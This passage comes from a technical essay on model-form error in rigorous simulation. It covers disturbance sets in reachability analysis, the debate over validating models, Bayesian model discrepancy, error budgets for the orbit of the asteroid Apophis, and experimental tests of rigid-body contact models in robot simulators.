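| Lorenz | 0.110 | 0.123 | 0.153 | 0.443 | 0.375 |
| Rössler | 0.0088 | 0.0093 | 0.0091 | 0.034 | 0.031 |
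| Jerk equation 16 | 0.042 | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.152 | 0.120 |
| DC-DC converter | 0.525 | 0.526 | 0.522 | 2.155 | 2.151 |

At the original disturbance level, Ariadne gave a tighter enclosure than Flow* on nine of the ten systems, although the two were almost equal on the DC-DC converter. With four times the disturbance, Flow* failed on the three most nonlinear systems but did better than Ariadne on the four closest to linear. Ariadne was usually slower, taking 28 seconds for the jet engine at the original level, compared with 7.4 seconds for Flow*.

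Larger disturbances make enclosures much wider and slower to compute. In the Lotka-Volterra model of predators and prey, a fourfold increase in the disturbance made the final box more than 12 times as wide and raised Ariadne's run time from 62 seconds to 84 minutes. Both populations are in equilibrium at 1, so the final box, which is 0.86 wide, gives little information about them.

The chemical reactor is a worse sign for practical use. Gonzalez and colleagues took it from earlier work but had to narrow its input ranges by a factor of 100, because none of the three tools could analyse the original problem. One reaction coefficient varied between 29.8 and 30.2 in their test, which implies an original range of 10 to 50. A disturbance set should be able to represent uncertainty that large.

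### What a disturbance set covers

The argument for putting model error inside the enclosure rests on a very short proof. Take the real motion x(t) and subtract the model's rate of change from the real one:

w(t) = x′(t) − f(x(t))

If w(t) lies in W at every instant, the real motion satisfies the differential inclusion by definition. If its starting state also lies in the starting set, any enclosure of the inclusion's solutions must contain the motion. This holds whether w comes from air resistance, a worn bearing, a drifting parameter, several of these at once or something else, and nobody has to identify the cause or write an equation for it. W can also change with time, since the method in *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings* (2025) allows for this.

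This generality makes the enclosure wide. An inclusion allows the disturbance to take its worst value at every instant, but random noise rarely pushes in the worst direction for long. *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (2026) compares a worst-case enclosure with a set that only has to contain the state with a chosen probability. The probabilistic set was two to three times smaller at the same tested coverage. But the state can still fall outside it, and computing it requires a probability distribution for the noise as well as a range.

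The disturbance set W is an assumption, like the equation itself, and solving the equation cannot justify it. If the real disturbance leaves W even briefly, the guarantee no longer applies. Engineers can sometimes take W from a physical law, as with dry friction, whose force at rest can have any value within a range, or they can fit W to measurements.

Researchers can sometimes prove that an enclosure covers model error, but only by comparison with another model. *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (2026) replaces nonlinear equations with linear ones, which are faster to work with, and bounds the difference as a disturbance. The paper proves that the resulting set contains everything the "true" closed-loop system can do. The true system here is the original nonlinear model, so the proof doesn't establish whether that model matches a physical robot.

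### States that the model leaves out

A disturbance set can also represent the effect of a variable missing from the model, if we can bound that effect. When a variable is missing, the real system's motion depends on its history as well as on the modeled state. For example, two systems with the same position and velocity can move differently because a motor in one is still responding to an earlier command or a bracket is still vibrating.

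Actuator delay is a simple case. Seiler, Jankovic and Hellstrom (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions With Unmodeled Dynamics Using Integral Quadratic Constraints*, simulated a point mass steering around a circular obstacle. In the model, the controller kept the mass out of the obstacle, as designed. When they added a delay of 0.13 seconds between command and force, the commands began to oscillate near the obstacle and the mass strayed slightly into it. Longer delays made the violations worse.

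If u(t) is the command and τ the delay, the missing effect is

w(t) = u(t − τ) − u(t)

This disturbance depends on the controller's commands, so it has no fixed bound unless the commands are limited. Suppose the motor can push with at most 10 N in either direction. The delayed force can then differ from the commanded one by as much as 20 N, and no controller limited to 10 N could counteract every disturbance in a set that wide. If the command also cannot change faster than 20 N per second, the difference over a delay of 0.13 seconds is at most 20 × 0.13, or 2.6 N. The same bound holds for a motor that responds gradually, with a time constant of 0.13 seconds.

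Seiler and colleagues replace the fixed bound with an integral quadratic constraint, which limits the accumulated energy of w to that of a filtered version of the command. The bound therefore shrinks when the command is almost constant, whereas the fixed set would still allow a 2.6 N error. To build the filter, a designer still has to know the longest possible delay.

A flexible mount is more dangerous because it can store energy. For example, a model may treat an instrument's bracket as rigid when the instrument on its bracket naturally vibrates 10 times a second. A steady acceleration of 5 m/s² bends the bracket by about 1.3 mm. If the acceleration reverses in time with the vibration, the bending can build up to about 81 mm when the damping is 1 per cent of the level that would stop the bracket from oscillating. With no damping, the bending can grow without limit, as in Kapela and Zgliczynski's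 example. An engineer who measured the bending only under steady acceleration would choose a disturbance set more than 60 times too small.

If engineers have a detailed model of the missing parts, they can calculate the bound. *Higher Order Methods for Differential Inclusions* (Gonzalez Živanović and Collins, 2012) describes how to replace a large model with a smaller one plus a bounded error that varies over time. For linear systems, *Order-Reduction Abstractions for Safety Verification of High-Dimensional Linear Systems* (2016) computes a bound on the output error by adding the part caused by the initial states to the part caused by the control inputs. This works for a bracket the engineers modelled and then left out to save computing time, but not for one they never thought about.

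Even a correct bound covers only the variables that remain in the model. If the bracket snaps when it bends by 50 mm, an enclosure of the robot's position and velocity cannot rule out a break, because the model has no variable for the bending. To prove that the bracket will not snap, the engineers would have to put the bending back into the equations.

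## The case for experiment: validation, model discrepancy and the asteroid Apophis

No calculation can show whether a model's equations are right, or whether the real disturbance stays inside the disturbance set. Many engineers and statisticians therefore hold that only measurements can reveal the size of model-form error, and that any verdict on a model applies only to a stated use and range of conditions. The asteroid Apophis is an unusually complete test of this view. Researchers enclosed parts of its orbit with validated integrators, separately estimated the numerical and physical errors in its predicted path, and later measured the force that mattered most.

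### Why nobody can prove a model true

Testing has limits too. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that nobody can prove a numerical model of a natural system true. They call such a proof "verification", whereas numerical verification means only checking that a program solves its equations correctly.

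In their view, proof is possible only in a closed system, such as logic or mathematics, where the meaning of every symbol is fixed. Models of the Earth are open systems. To model groundwater, for example, a hydrologist has to specify how easily water passes through each block of rock. The blocks may be metres or kilometres across, but most measurements come from much smaller samples. A geochemist often has to assume that minerals and water have reached equilibrium, although many rocks contain evidence that they have not.

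If the prediction fails, any of these extra assumptions could be at fault. If it succeeds, two wrong assumptions may have cancelled out, as two errors partly did in the coarse simulation of the dropped ball. A different model might fit the same data equally well. A successful prediction can make a model more probable, but inferring that the model is true is a logical fallacy. Someone who promises to stay home if it rains may stay home in sunshine too, so finding them at home does not prove that it is raining.

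Oreskes and colleagues accept that the mathematical parts of a model can be proved correct. But they point out that a match between a numerical solution and an exact one does not show whether either matches the physical world. The same is true of an enclosure, which only makes the match between the two solutions certain.

They also had evidence from practice. The hydrologist Leonard Konikow and his co-workers compared groundwater models that had matched past data well with later data, and found that many did very badly. In a review of five such studies, no model had predicted the future accurately. In some cases the modellers had misunderstood the system, and in others conditions had changed unexpectedly. Several models relied on measurements from too short a period.

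Holding back some of the data does not always provide an independent test of a model. Hydrologists often tuned a model on one part of their data and tested it on the rest. Oreskes and colleagues observe that the test usually went badly, so the modellers adjusted the model again. The held-back data then became tuning data too.

### Testing whether a model is good enough

Engineers can reply that a model only has to be accurate enough for a particular job. For a drop of 1 m, the drag-free model of the falling ball predicts an impact speed of 4.43 m/s, and the ball with a terminal speed of 30 m/s actually lands at 4.41 m/s. If the job requires speeds within 1 per cent for drops of up to 1 m, the model is accurate enough, even though it leaves out the air. For a drop of 100 m, its prediction is 16 m/s too high. An experimenter can check both results with a ball and a speed sensor.

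This reply is consistent with Roache's rule that people validate calculations, not codes. The test must also specify the output. The National Research Council makes this point about numerical error, which can differ greatly between the pressure at one point and the average pressure over a region, for example. Model-form error also varies between outputs, since the drag-free model could match the ball's impact speed or its fall time, but not both.

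Oreskes and colleagues had already considered a version of this reply. Analysts working on the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada had suggested that a model only has to be good enough for its intended use, which for them meant showing that the site would meet federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues objected that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. C. F. Tsang proposed validating models for a specific process, site or range of use, and relaxing the accuracy requirement if the data could not support it. Oreskes and colleagues asked who would decide what accuracy is acceptable.

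Those objections concern the choice of standard, and a model can still pass or fail a standard once someone has chosen it. A harder problem is that the intended use may be impossible to test. An engineer can repeat a 1 m drop a thousand times, but nobody can watch a repository for thousands of years before deciding whether to build it. Oreskes and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for long forecasts of systems that may change, and weakest for repeatable tasks under controlled conditions.

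The dispute is partly about what "validation" means. Rykiel (1996) noted that some ecologists considered validating models essential and others considered it impossible. Both can be right if the first group means testing whether a model is adequate and the second means proving it true. Many numerical analysts agree that the physics is the harder part. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argue that numerical verification can achieve a high degree of confidence and that validation is the main bottleneck.

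### The simple machine

Statisticians have tried to include the gap between model and reality in the analysis of the measurements. The standard equation comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, published in 2001. In slightly simplified form it is

measurement = model output + discrepancy + noise

or, in symbols,

zᵢ = η(xᵢ, θ) + δ(xᵢ) + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is the setting of the i-th experiment, θ stands for the model's unknown constants, and εᵢ is random measurement error. The model discrepancy δ(x) is an unknown function that represents model-form error. Unlike measurement error, it does not average out over repeated experiments at the same setting, because its value there is fixed.

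O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, shows what happens when an analyst leaves δ out. His example is a machine that turns effort x into work y. The model is y = θx, where the constant θ is the machine's efficiency. The true efficiency is 0.65, but the real machine also loses work to friction, and the loss grows with effort:

y = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

The next table gives the efficiency that O'Hagan obtained by fitting the frictionless model to simulated noisy measurements, with the standard deviation in brackets.

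| Measurements | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the last column, the true value of 0.65 lies 5 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 measurements and 17 standard deviations from it with 91. Extra data reduces the uncertainty due to noise, so the analyst becomes more confident in a wrong number. The one estimate close to the truth, 0.656, was luck, and the estimate moved away with more data. An analyst could notice a warning sign without knowing the true efficiency, because the fitted constant falls from 0.605 to 0.529 as the range of effort changes, and a real constant should not depend on where someone measures it.

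A rigorous calculation cannot fix this. Suppose an engineer fits the efficiency to the 91 measurements between 0.1 and 4 and allows three standard deviations on either side, which gives a range of 0.535 to 0.607. An enclosure of the model's output at an effort of 6 then runs from 3.21 to 3.64, but the real machine delivers 3.00. The true efficiency would make the prediction worse, at 3.90, because the lower fitted value partly compensates for the friction missing from the model.

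### Why discrepancy is hard to learn

O'Hagan then restores the discrepancy term δ, modelling it as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves in which nearby points tend to have similar values. The range of plausible efficiencies becomes much wider and no longer narrows onto a wrong value as data accumulates, but it still does not include 0.65.

This happens because the data cannot separate the efficiency from the discrepancy. At an effort of 4, the machine produces 2.17 units of work. An efficiency of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.43 gives that result, and so does an efficiency of 0.50 with a discrepancy of +0.17. For any efficiency, some discrepancy curve makes the model match the machine exactly at every setting. Even unlimited measurements would therefore reveal the sum of the two terms but not how to divide it.

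The sum is enough for predictions within the measured range. At an effort of 1.5, O'Hagan's predictions were accurate and improved with more data. Outside the range, the measurements contain little information about δ. Far from the data, a standard Gaussian process returns to its average, here zero, so the prediction is that of the fitted model alone. At an effort of 20, the frictionless model with an efficiency of 0.571 predicts 11.4 units of work, but the real machine produces 6.5. The real machine cannot exceed 13 units at any effort, while the model has no upper limit.

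Extrapolation in time is no safer, as O'Hagan's second example shows. An object in a hot medium warms up, then cools as the medium cools. He fitted a model that described the cooling slightly wrongly to 91 measurements from the first two units of time. The fitted model predicted a peak temperature of 14.75, with a standard deviation of 0.38, at time 3.61. The real peak was 12.17 at time 2.24, just after the measurements ended.

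Better assumptions about the discrepancy can help. An engineer who knows that the machine has friction can assume that the discrepancy is zero at zero effort, starts out flat and then becomes increasingly negative. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), who studied the machine, recovered the true efficiency only when they used realistic assumptions about the discrepancy. To extrapolate, the engineer also has to know how friction behaves at efforts that nobody has tried, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging". An engineer who fits a bounded set to the measurements, instead of a probability distribution, faces the same question about what happens beyond them.

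### Validated orbits

Planetary motion is much better understood than most machines, and Moore used it for some of the first practical applications of interval methods. Berz and Makino, in *Validated Integration of Asteroid Orbits*, later used Taylor models to exclude collisions between near-Earth asteroids and the Earth. They described a full model of solar-system dynamics, with relativistic and other corrections, that is typically accurate to within kilometres. Their enclosures were only a few per cent too large over periods of up to 100 years. Neumaier's (2002) review *Taylor forms*, which also discusses the method's limits, calls the verified integration of asteroid motion a highlight.

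Apophis is a harder case because it will pass close to the Earth. Astronomers discovered it in 2004 and briefly gave it a 2.7 per cent chance of hitting the Earth on 13 April 2029. They soon used older images to rule that out, but a small chance of impact in 2036 remained. In 2029 the asteroid will still pass about 38,000 km from the Earth's centre.

Bernelli-Zazzera, Lavagna and colleagues (2009), in *NEO Encounter 2029*, a study for the European Space Agency on which Berz and Makino also worked, tried to enclose the 2029 encounter. For the nine-year approach they included these forces:

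- the gravity of the Sun, the eight planets and Pluto, with each planet and its moons treated as one body
- the relativistic corrections to that gravity
- the daily part of the Yarkovsky effect, a weak thrust that arises because the asteroid's surface absorbs sunlight and radiates the heat away after the asteroid has turned

They left out other asteroids, the pressure of sunlight, the seasonal part of the Yarkovsky effect and, during the approach, the Earth's slightly flattened shape.

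The equations also required the planets' positions at every moment, which the team first calculated from simple elliptical orbits. By the end of the approach, the computed position was wrong by about 0.01 astronomical units, or 1.5 million km, and the enclosure never came close enough for the Earth's gravity to bend the path noticeably. The validated integration therefore excluded an encounter that astronomers fully expect. A better formula for the planets reduced the error about tenfold and produced an encounter, but with the wrong details. The most accurate formula gave a realistic path, but it joined separate curves end to end, and a Taylor model is not guaranteed to remain valid across a join. The integration failed near the closest point to the Earth with either of the better formulas.

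An improved integrator finally enclosed the whole flyby, from three days before the closest approach to three days after it. To make this possible, the team kept only the Earth and the Sun as attracting bodies, ignored the Earth's flattening and went back to elliptical orbits. The starting state came from a non-rigorous integration. The calculation took 1.8 hours on a laptop for the smaller of two sets of starting states and 8.9 hours for the larger. It excluded an impact in 2029 for every state in both sets, a result that Bernelli-Zazzera and colleagues describe as rigorous "within the model used". They did not produce a validated enclosure of the return in 2036 and concluded that assessing that hazard would require a more accurate physical model.

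The runs for the nine-year approach used shrink wrapping, a technique Makino and Berz invented to absorb the remainder interval into the polynomial. In *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited*, Bünger (2017) gave examples that point to a flaw in their theorem on the technique, and proved a corrected version. The original proof of the asteroid enclosures was therefore incomplete, though this does not show that the enclosures were wrong.

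### The error budget for 2036

Giorgini, Benner and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting the Earth encounters of (99942) Apophis*, had already estimated how much each omission mattered. They started from the standard model for asteroid orbits, which contains the relativistic gravity of the Sun, the planets, the Moon and the three largest asteroids in the main belt. They added or changed one part of the physics at a time and compared the predicted positions. To measure numerical error, they ran the same equations in ordinary 64-bit and much more precise 128-bit arithmetic.

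| Source of error | Shift by April 2029 | Shift by April 2036 | In Earth radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight pressure and Yarkovsky effect | 13 to 755 km | 522,000 to 30,120,000 km | 82 to 4,720 |
| Planets' positions and masses | up to 3 km | up to 148,000 km | up to 23 |
| Earth treated as a point | negligible | 19,000 km | 2.9 |
| Omitted asteroids | about 0.35 km | up to 14,700 km | up to 2.3 |
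| Numerical error, typical run | about 0.01 km | a few hundred km | about 0.1 |
| Numerical error, worst run | 0.36 km | 14,300 km | 2.2 |

Sunlight has by far the largest effect. Even its smallest estimated shift is about 37 times the worst numerical error. An enclosure of the standard model's orbit would have removed only the uncertainty in the last two rows of the table, leaving thousands of Earth radii of uncertainty from forces outside the model.

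Giorgini and colleagues warned that, without knowledge of the asteroid's physical properties, "impact could be excluded while the actual dynamics still permit it". In their example, the standard model uses the measurements they expected astronomers to have by the end of 2011 and predicts the asteroid's 2029 position to within about 860 km either way along its orbit. The effects of sunlight could extend this range by up to 570 km in one direction and 250 km in the other, so the realistic range would be −1,430 to +1,110 km. If the paths leading to a later impact lay between −1,430 and −860 km, an analyst using the standard model would tend to rule out an impact that was still possible.

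They combined measurement with a parameter box. They considered asteroid diameters from 210 to 350 m, a range of densities and reflectivities, and three extreme directions for the spin axis, and added the largest resulting shifts to the statistical uncertainty. This also gave a test of whether the standard model was adequate for ruling out an impact. With the 2011 data, if the model predicted a miss of more than 7,030 Earth radii in 2036, anyone could rule out an impact without learning more about the asteroid, because the model's error would be smaller than that margin.

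Later measurements show that such a box can easily be too small. *Apophis source population and Earth encounter frequency of Apophis-like bodies* (Brož, Binzel and colleagues, 2026) lists diameters of 340 m from radar, 380 m from infrared and 420 m from the asteroid's passage in front of stars. Two of the three lie outside the range that Giorgini and colleagues used. Sunlight accelerates a larger asteroid less, so their upper limit of 4,720 Earth radii probably still holds.

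Orbit fitting has the same problem as the simple machine, because some of the error from missing physics ends up in the fitted constants. When Giorgini and colleagues changed the planetary data but kept the asteroid's fitted starting state, its predicted position in 2036 moved by 23,100 km. When they also refitted the orbit, the predicted position moved by 148,000 km. The new data changed the Earth's mass by only 0.0000136 per cent and the Earth's position during a 2004 encounter by about 1 km.

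### Why the numerics still mattered

Supporters of rigorous numerics can point to the same table. The 2029 flyby magnifies a small error in position about 40,000 times by 2036, whatever caused it. In the worst run, a numerical error of 0.36 km grew to 14,300 km. Leaving out the smaller asteroids caused a shift of 0.35 km, which grew to 14,700 km. An analyst who used only 64-bit arithmetic could have mistaken one for the other.

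The large numerical errors occurred when the 64-bit program could not meet its accuracy limit for each step and automatically relaxed it. The 128-bit runs always met a stricter limit, although they took about 30 times as long. Giorgini and colleagues could attribute the remaining differences to asteroids, sunlight or the Earth's shape only because they had first made the numerical error negligible.

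They did this without a formal proof, by comparing two levels of precision. They could also rely on the program's record, because it had predicted a spacecraft's distance from the Earth to within about 2 m over a year. In another test, they ran the orbit of the asteroid Apollo back 100 years and forward again, and it returned to within 1 km of its starting point. The spacecraft test checks the physics and the numerics together, while the Apollo test checks only the numerics because the effect of a wrong force would cancel out on the way back.

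For Apophis, good numerics were necessary but a rigorous enclosure was not. An enclosure's one advantage over comparing two runs is that it would have shown any loss of arithmetic accuracy during the flyby without a second program, because the computed set would have become visibly wider.

### How measurement settled the question

Measurements can also be wrong. In January 2005, radar echoes from the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico revealed an error of 1.4 arcseconds in the older images of Apophis. Correcting it moved the predicted 2029 encounter 28,000 km closer to Earth. The earlier analysis had put the odds against such a large change at about two million to one, because it assumed that the images had no systematic error. The radar exposed the mistake because it measured distance and speed by a different method.

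The Yarkovsky effect took longer to measure because it starts so small. If a steady thrust changes the size of an orbit at a rate r, the asteroid's position along the orbit shifts by roughly

s = ¾ n r t²

where n is the asteroid's angular speed around the Sun and t is the time. Brož and colleagues report that the semi-major axis of Apophis's orbit, half its longest diameter, shrinks by 0.00133 astronomical units per million years, which is about 200 m a year. The formula then gives a shift of about 4 km after two years, but about 540 km between September 2006, the starting date that Giorgini and colleagues used, and April 2029. That falls inside the range of 285 to 652 km that they had calculated for an asteroid spinning in the opposite direction to its orbit. After the flyby's magnification it would become roughly 22 million km, or 3,400 Earth radii, by 2036.

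Oreskes and colleagues had warned of this pattern, in which an error too small to spoil the fit to existing data grows large in a long forecast. More observations solved the problem here because researchers knew what to look for and could add the thrust to the equations as one unknown constant, fitted along with the orbit. Benet and Pérez Hernández (2024) did this in *Transversal Yarkovsky acceleration for Apophis through jet transport*, using optical and radar observations from the asteroid's 2021 flyby. They obtained an acceleration parameter of −2.899 × 10⁻¹⁴ astronomical units per day squared, with an uncertainty of less than 1 per cent. An error of 1 per cent in the thrust changes the asteroid's position by less than 1 km between 2021 and 2029.

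The fitted constant also made much of the missing physical detail unnecessary. Apophis tumbles as it spins, and its diameter is still uncertain by tens of metres, but its orbit depends mainly on the thrust these properties together produce. Measuring the thrust therefore turned most of the model-form error into a small parameter error. Adding a friction term with one unknown constant would do the same for the simple machine, provided the term had the right form. Experiments on contact and friction seldom start from such a well-established equation.

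Apophis will pass the Earth safely in April 2029. According to Brož and colleagues, more than two decades of tracking have ruled out any threat for the next few centuries. Beyond that, tiny differences in the orbit grow too large for anyone to predict a specific outcome. In their simulations of many slightly different copies of the asteroid, objects on similar orbits had a 19 per cent chance of hitting the Earth over a typical lifetime of about 30 million years.

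## Whether parameter ranges can cover real contact and friction

For Apophis, one fitted constant could replace most of the missing physics. Robot simulators take a similar approach to collisions and sliding, describing each contact mainly by two constants. An engineer who is unsure of their values can give the solver a range for each. Experiments can show whether any pair of constants matches a real contact.

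### Idealized contact and how simulators soften it

Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models*, tested six models of impact that share these idealizations:

- The objects do not deform.
- An impact takes no time, so velocities jump while positions stay the same.
- The objects touch at a single point, which can transmit a push but not a twist.
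- Two constants govern every impact. The coefficient of friction, μ, limits the sideways force to μ times the normal force, which acts perpendicular to the surface. The coefficient of restitution, e, sets the rebound, from 0 for none to 1 for a full one.

For contact that lasts, Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, start from the Signorini condition:

gap ≥ 0, normal force ≥ 0, gap × normal force = 0

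Objects cannot overlap, a contact cannot pull, and no force acts across a gap. Under Coulomb's law, friction opposes sliding with a force equal to the friction coefficient μ times the normal force. These rules do not give the force as a function of the motion, because the normal force can have any positive value at zero gap, and friction can have any value up to μ times the normal force at zero sliding speed.

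These jumps make the equations hard to solve, and rigidity can leave the forces undetermined. A rigid table with four legs, for example, can share its weight among them in infinitely many ways without moving. Simulators therefore relax the laws. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, compared three widely used programs that did so differently:

- Drake let objects overlap slightly and pushed them apart with a stiff spring and damper. At overlap d, the normal force was k(1 + b d′)d, where k is the stiffness, b the damping and d′ the rate at which the overlap grows. A steep but smooth curve replaced the jump in Coulomb's law.
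- MuJoCo, popular in reinforcement learning, replaced the exact laws with a convex optimization problem, which has exactly one solution at each time step. As a side effect, objects can glide along without quite touching, or creep where they should stick.
- Bullet, first written for computer graphics, kept rigid contact and Coulomb friction. It adjusted the forces one contact at a time and could stop before they were all consistent.

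Drake has changed since then, and *ComFree-Sim* (2026) describes both Drake and MuJoCo as solving contact by convex optimization.

### The energy ellipse and spin reversal

Rigid-body mechanics alone does not determine how an object leaves an impact. If v is the velocity of the contact point before the impact and P is the impulse (force multiplied by time), the velocity afterwards is

v⁺ = v + M⁻¹P

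The matrix M describes how strongly the object resists being pushed at that point. An impact cannot add energy, so v⁺ must also satisfy

v⁺ᵀ M v⁺ ≤ vᵀ M v

The impulses that meet this condition fill an ellipse when sideways impulse is plotted against normal impulse. Fazeli and colleagues call it the energy ellipse. The object also must not move into the surface, which excludes part of the ellipse. Each contact model then adds rules to select one point from the part that remains.

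A uniform 1 kg disc hits the floor at 2 m/s while its contact point slides to the right at 3 m/s. The contact point responds to a normal impulse like a 1 kg mass, but to a sideways impulse like a 1/3 kg mass, because a sideways push also spins the disc. The energy condition therefore requires s²/3 + v² ≤ 7, where s and v are the contact point's sideways and vertical speeds after the impact, in m/s.

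With e = 0.5 the disc rebounds at 1 m/s, which takes a normal impulse of 3 N s. Stopping the sliding takes a sideways impulse of 1 N s. If μ is 0.2, friction supplies 0.6 N s and the contact point still slides at 1.2 m/s after the impact. If μ is 1/3 or more, the sliding stops, and raising μ further has no effect.

The contact point could also leave to the left, at up to 4.2 m/s, without violating energy conservation. A rubber ball can rebound this way because its surface stretches sideways during the impact and springs back. Fazeli and colleagues found such spin reversals in their data. None of the six models can produce one for any values of μ and e, because friction in these models can stop the sliding but not reverse it. Some other models add a third constant for sideways rebound, but its physical meaning is debatable.

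### What 1,718 drops revealed

To collect the data, a robot dropped a flat plastic object between two lubricated vertical sheets of glass, onto an aluminium plate. It varied the starting position and velocity, and cameras tracked the object 250 times a second. Of the 2,000 drops, 1,718 passed checks for lost frames, impossible changes in energy and departures from a smooth path in free fall.

Fazeli and colleagues fitted each model's constants to random samples of 120 impacts. They also checked how many of the measured impacts each model could reproduce when its two constants could take any allowed values, chosen separately for each drop.

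| Impact model | Fitted friction | Fitted restitution | Impacts it could reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drumwright-Shell | 0.081 | 0.516 | 35.5% |
| Anitescu-Potra, Poisson version | 0.101 | 0.526 | 35.7% |
| Anitescu-Potra, Newton version | 0.084 | 0.547 | 45.8% |
| Mirtich | 0.062 | 0.558 | 41.3% |
| Wang-Mason | 0.120 | 0.537 | 45.5% |
| Whittaker | 0.111 | 0.484 | 45.6% |

A parameter box that included every coefficient of friction and every coefficient of restitution from 0 to 1 would have missed more than half of the measured impacts, whichever model the solver used.

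A narrower box would have done worse. Fazeli and colleagues measured a friction coefficient of 0.3 when they slid the same plastic down an aluminium slope. Allowing 20 per cent either way gives a range of 0.24 to 0.36, which excludes the best value for all six models. Using the slope value also made the impact predictions much worse. In an impact, the fitted coefficient has to compensate for deformation, vibration and twisting that the model leaves out, much as the fitted efficiency compensated for friction in O'Hagan's simple machine. The best coefficients also varied widely from drop to drop.

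Fazeli and colleagues caution that they cannot fully separate the error of the rigid-body assumptions from the error of their sensors. The percentages in the table are sensitive to noise because an impulse just outside a model's range counts as a miss, and the range is sometimes very narrow. For example, if the disc's contact point slid at 0.03 m/s, friction could supply an impulse of at most 0.01 N s, and a tiny measurement error could put the measured impulse outside the range.

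However, noise cannot explain all of the misfit. In *Learning Data-Efficient Rigid-Body Contact Models*, Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues (2017) calculated the best prediction that any impulse at a single point could give for each drop. Statistical models trained on the data approached this bound but did not exceed it when limited to an impulse at a point. Models that also included a twist at the contact were clearly more accurate than the bound after about 300 training examples. Random noise is unpredictable, so at least part of the error must be systematic. A small contact patch is a likely cause, because a force spread over an area, unlike a force at a point, can exert a twist at the contact.

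### Where simulators do well

Acosta and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion from 550 tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They tuned friction, stiffness and damping in each program to match the recorded motion.

| Simulator | Fitted friction | Average position error | Average rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 0.10 | 1.4 cm | 16.5° |
| MuJoCo | 0.22 | 2.5 cm | 21.7° |
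| Bullet | 0.36 | 1.5 cm | 16.5° |

They consider this a success because all three programs reproduced most of the motion, including impacts with friction. A wide range of stiffness values worked about equally well, so an engineer may not need to measure stiffness precisely. Most of the large errors came from a minority of tosses, often ones in which an edge or corner struck the table. In some of these, the simulated cube slid where the real one bounced, and it came to rest on a different face.

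The friction values are less reassuring. Tilting the table until the cube slid gave a coefficient of 0.18, but no simulator worked best near that value, even though the predictions were sensitive to the coefficient. Under Coulomb's law, a cube sliding at 1 m/s stops after 51 cm if μ is 0.10 and after 14 cm if μ is 0.36. So a coefficient tuned to tosses in one simulator can be badly wrong for plain sliding, or for tosses in another simulator. Acosta and colleagues used time steps of 1/1480 of a second, and smaller steps did not improve any simulator's predictions, so better numerics would not have helped much.

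The same team also simulated 22 landings of Cassie, a two-legged robot, in Drake and MuJoCo. They started each simulation just before touchdown and applied the motor torques recorded from the real robot. Over the 50 milliseconds around impact, both programs closely matched the vertical velocity of Cassie's pelvis, including how quickly it changed. The feet hardly slipped, so the friction coefficient made little difference. The worst errors came when Cassie landed on the backs of its feet and the simulated robot twisted too much. Acosta and colleagues suspect that the real feet resisted twisting because they touched the ground over an area, while the simulated feet touched it only at points.

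Rigid models can be accurate even without tuning. Van Steen, Stokbroekx and colleagues (2024), in *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation*, studied robot arms striking and grabbing objects. They measured friction separately, set restitution to zero and simulated each impact as instantaneous. The predicted velocities after impact differed from those identified in experiments by 3.1 per cent on average. The arms vibrate after an impact, so the researchers could not read off the real velocity directly. They identified it by trying different predicted velocities in the robot's controller and finding which one needed the least correction.

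A rigid contact model deliberately ignores vibrations. In a simulated example, *Predicting the Post-Impact Velocity of a Robotic Arm via Rigid Multibody Models* (2020) found that the rigid and compliant models differed over a few milliseconds, but the rigid model matched the average response. These results suggest that rigid contact models work best for overall motion after an impact in which the surfaces stay together, and worst for an object that bounces and spins freely.

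### Contact tests in 2026

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *GAUGE*. They ran three current simulators with separately measured friction and restitution and left all other settings at their defaults. They then compared each simulated path with the average of repeated real trials. In the table, a value of 1 means the simulation was as far from this average as a typical real trial.

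| Task | Isaac Sim | Genesis | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cube sliding down a slope | 0.61 | 0.58 | 1.95 |
| Metal cube on a turntable | 0.17 | 0.57 | 20.04 |
| Falling plastic tetrahedron | 1.26 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Falling plastic wedges and pyramids | 1.53 | 10.04 | 6.05 |
| Bouncing rubber ball | 15.63 | 22.50 | 22.71 |

The contrast between sliding and bouncing is partly due to the scale, since the real sliding trials varied about seven times as much as the bouncing ones. In absolute terms, the best simulated bounce still had almost four times the error of the best simulated slide.

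The simulators did especially badly on Newton's cradle, a row of hanging metal balls in which a ball striking one end sends the ball at the other end swinging out. About 93 per cent of the momentum passed through the real row, but only about 19 per cent in Isaac Sim and 24 per cent in Newton. Genesis produced no valid run. Part of the error in these tests may be numerical, because the programs took 180 steps per second and a ball falling at 3 m/s moves 17 mm between steps.

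In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence of numerical error. They rolled a steel ball down a slope into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, each 2 cm wide, and recorded where the cubes were after five seconds. They repeated this 16 times and simulated it in seven programs with measured friction and restitution. They then paired simulated cubes with real ones as closely as possible. The average distance between paired cubes was 2.5 to 5.4 cm for six of the programs, but 212 cm for the seventh, Madrona, because friction did not reliably slow the cubes.

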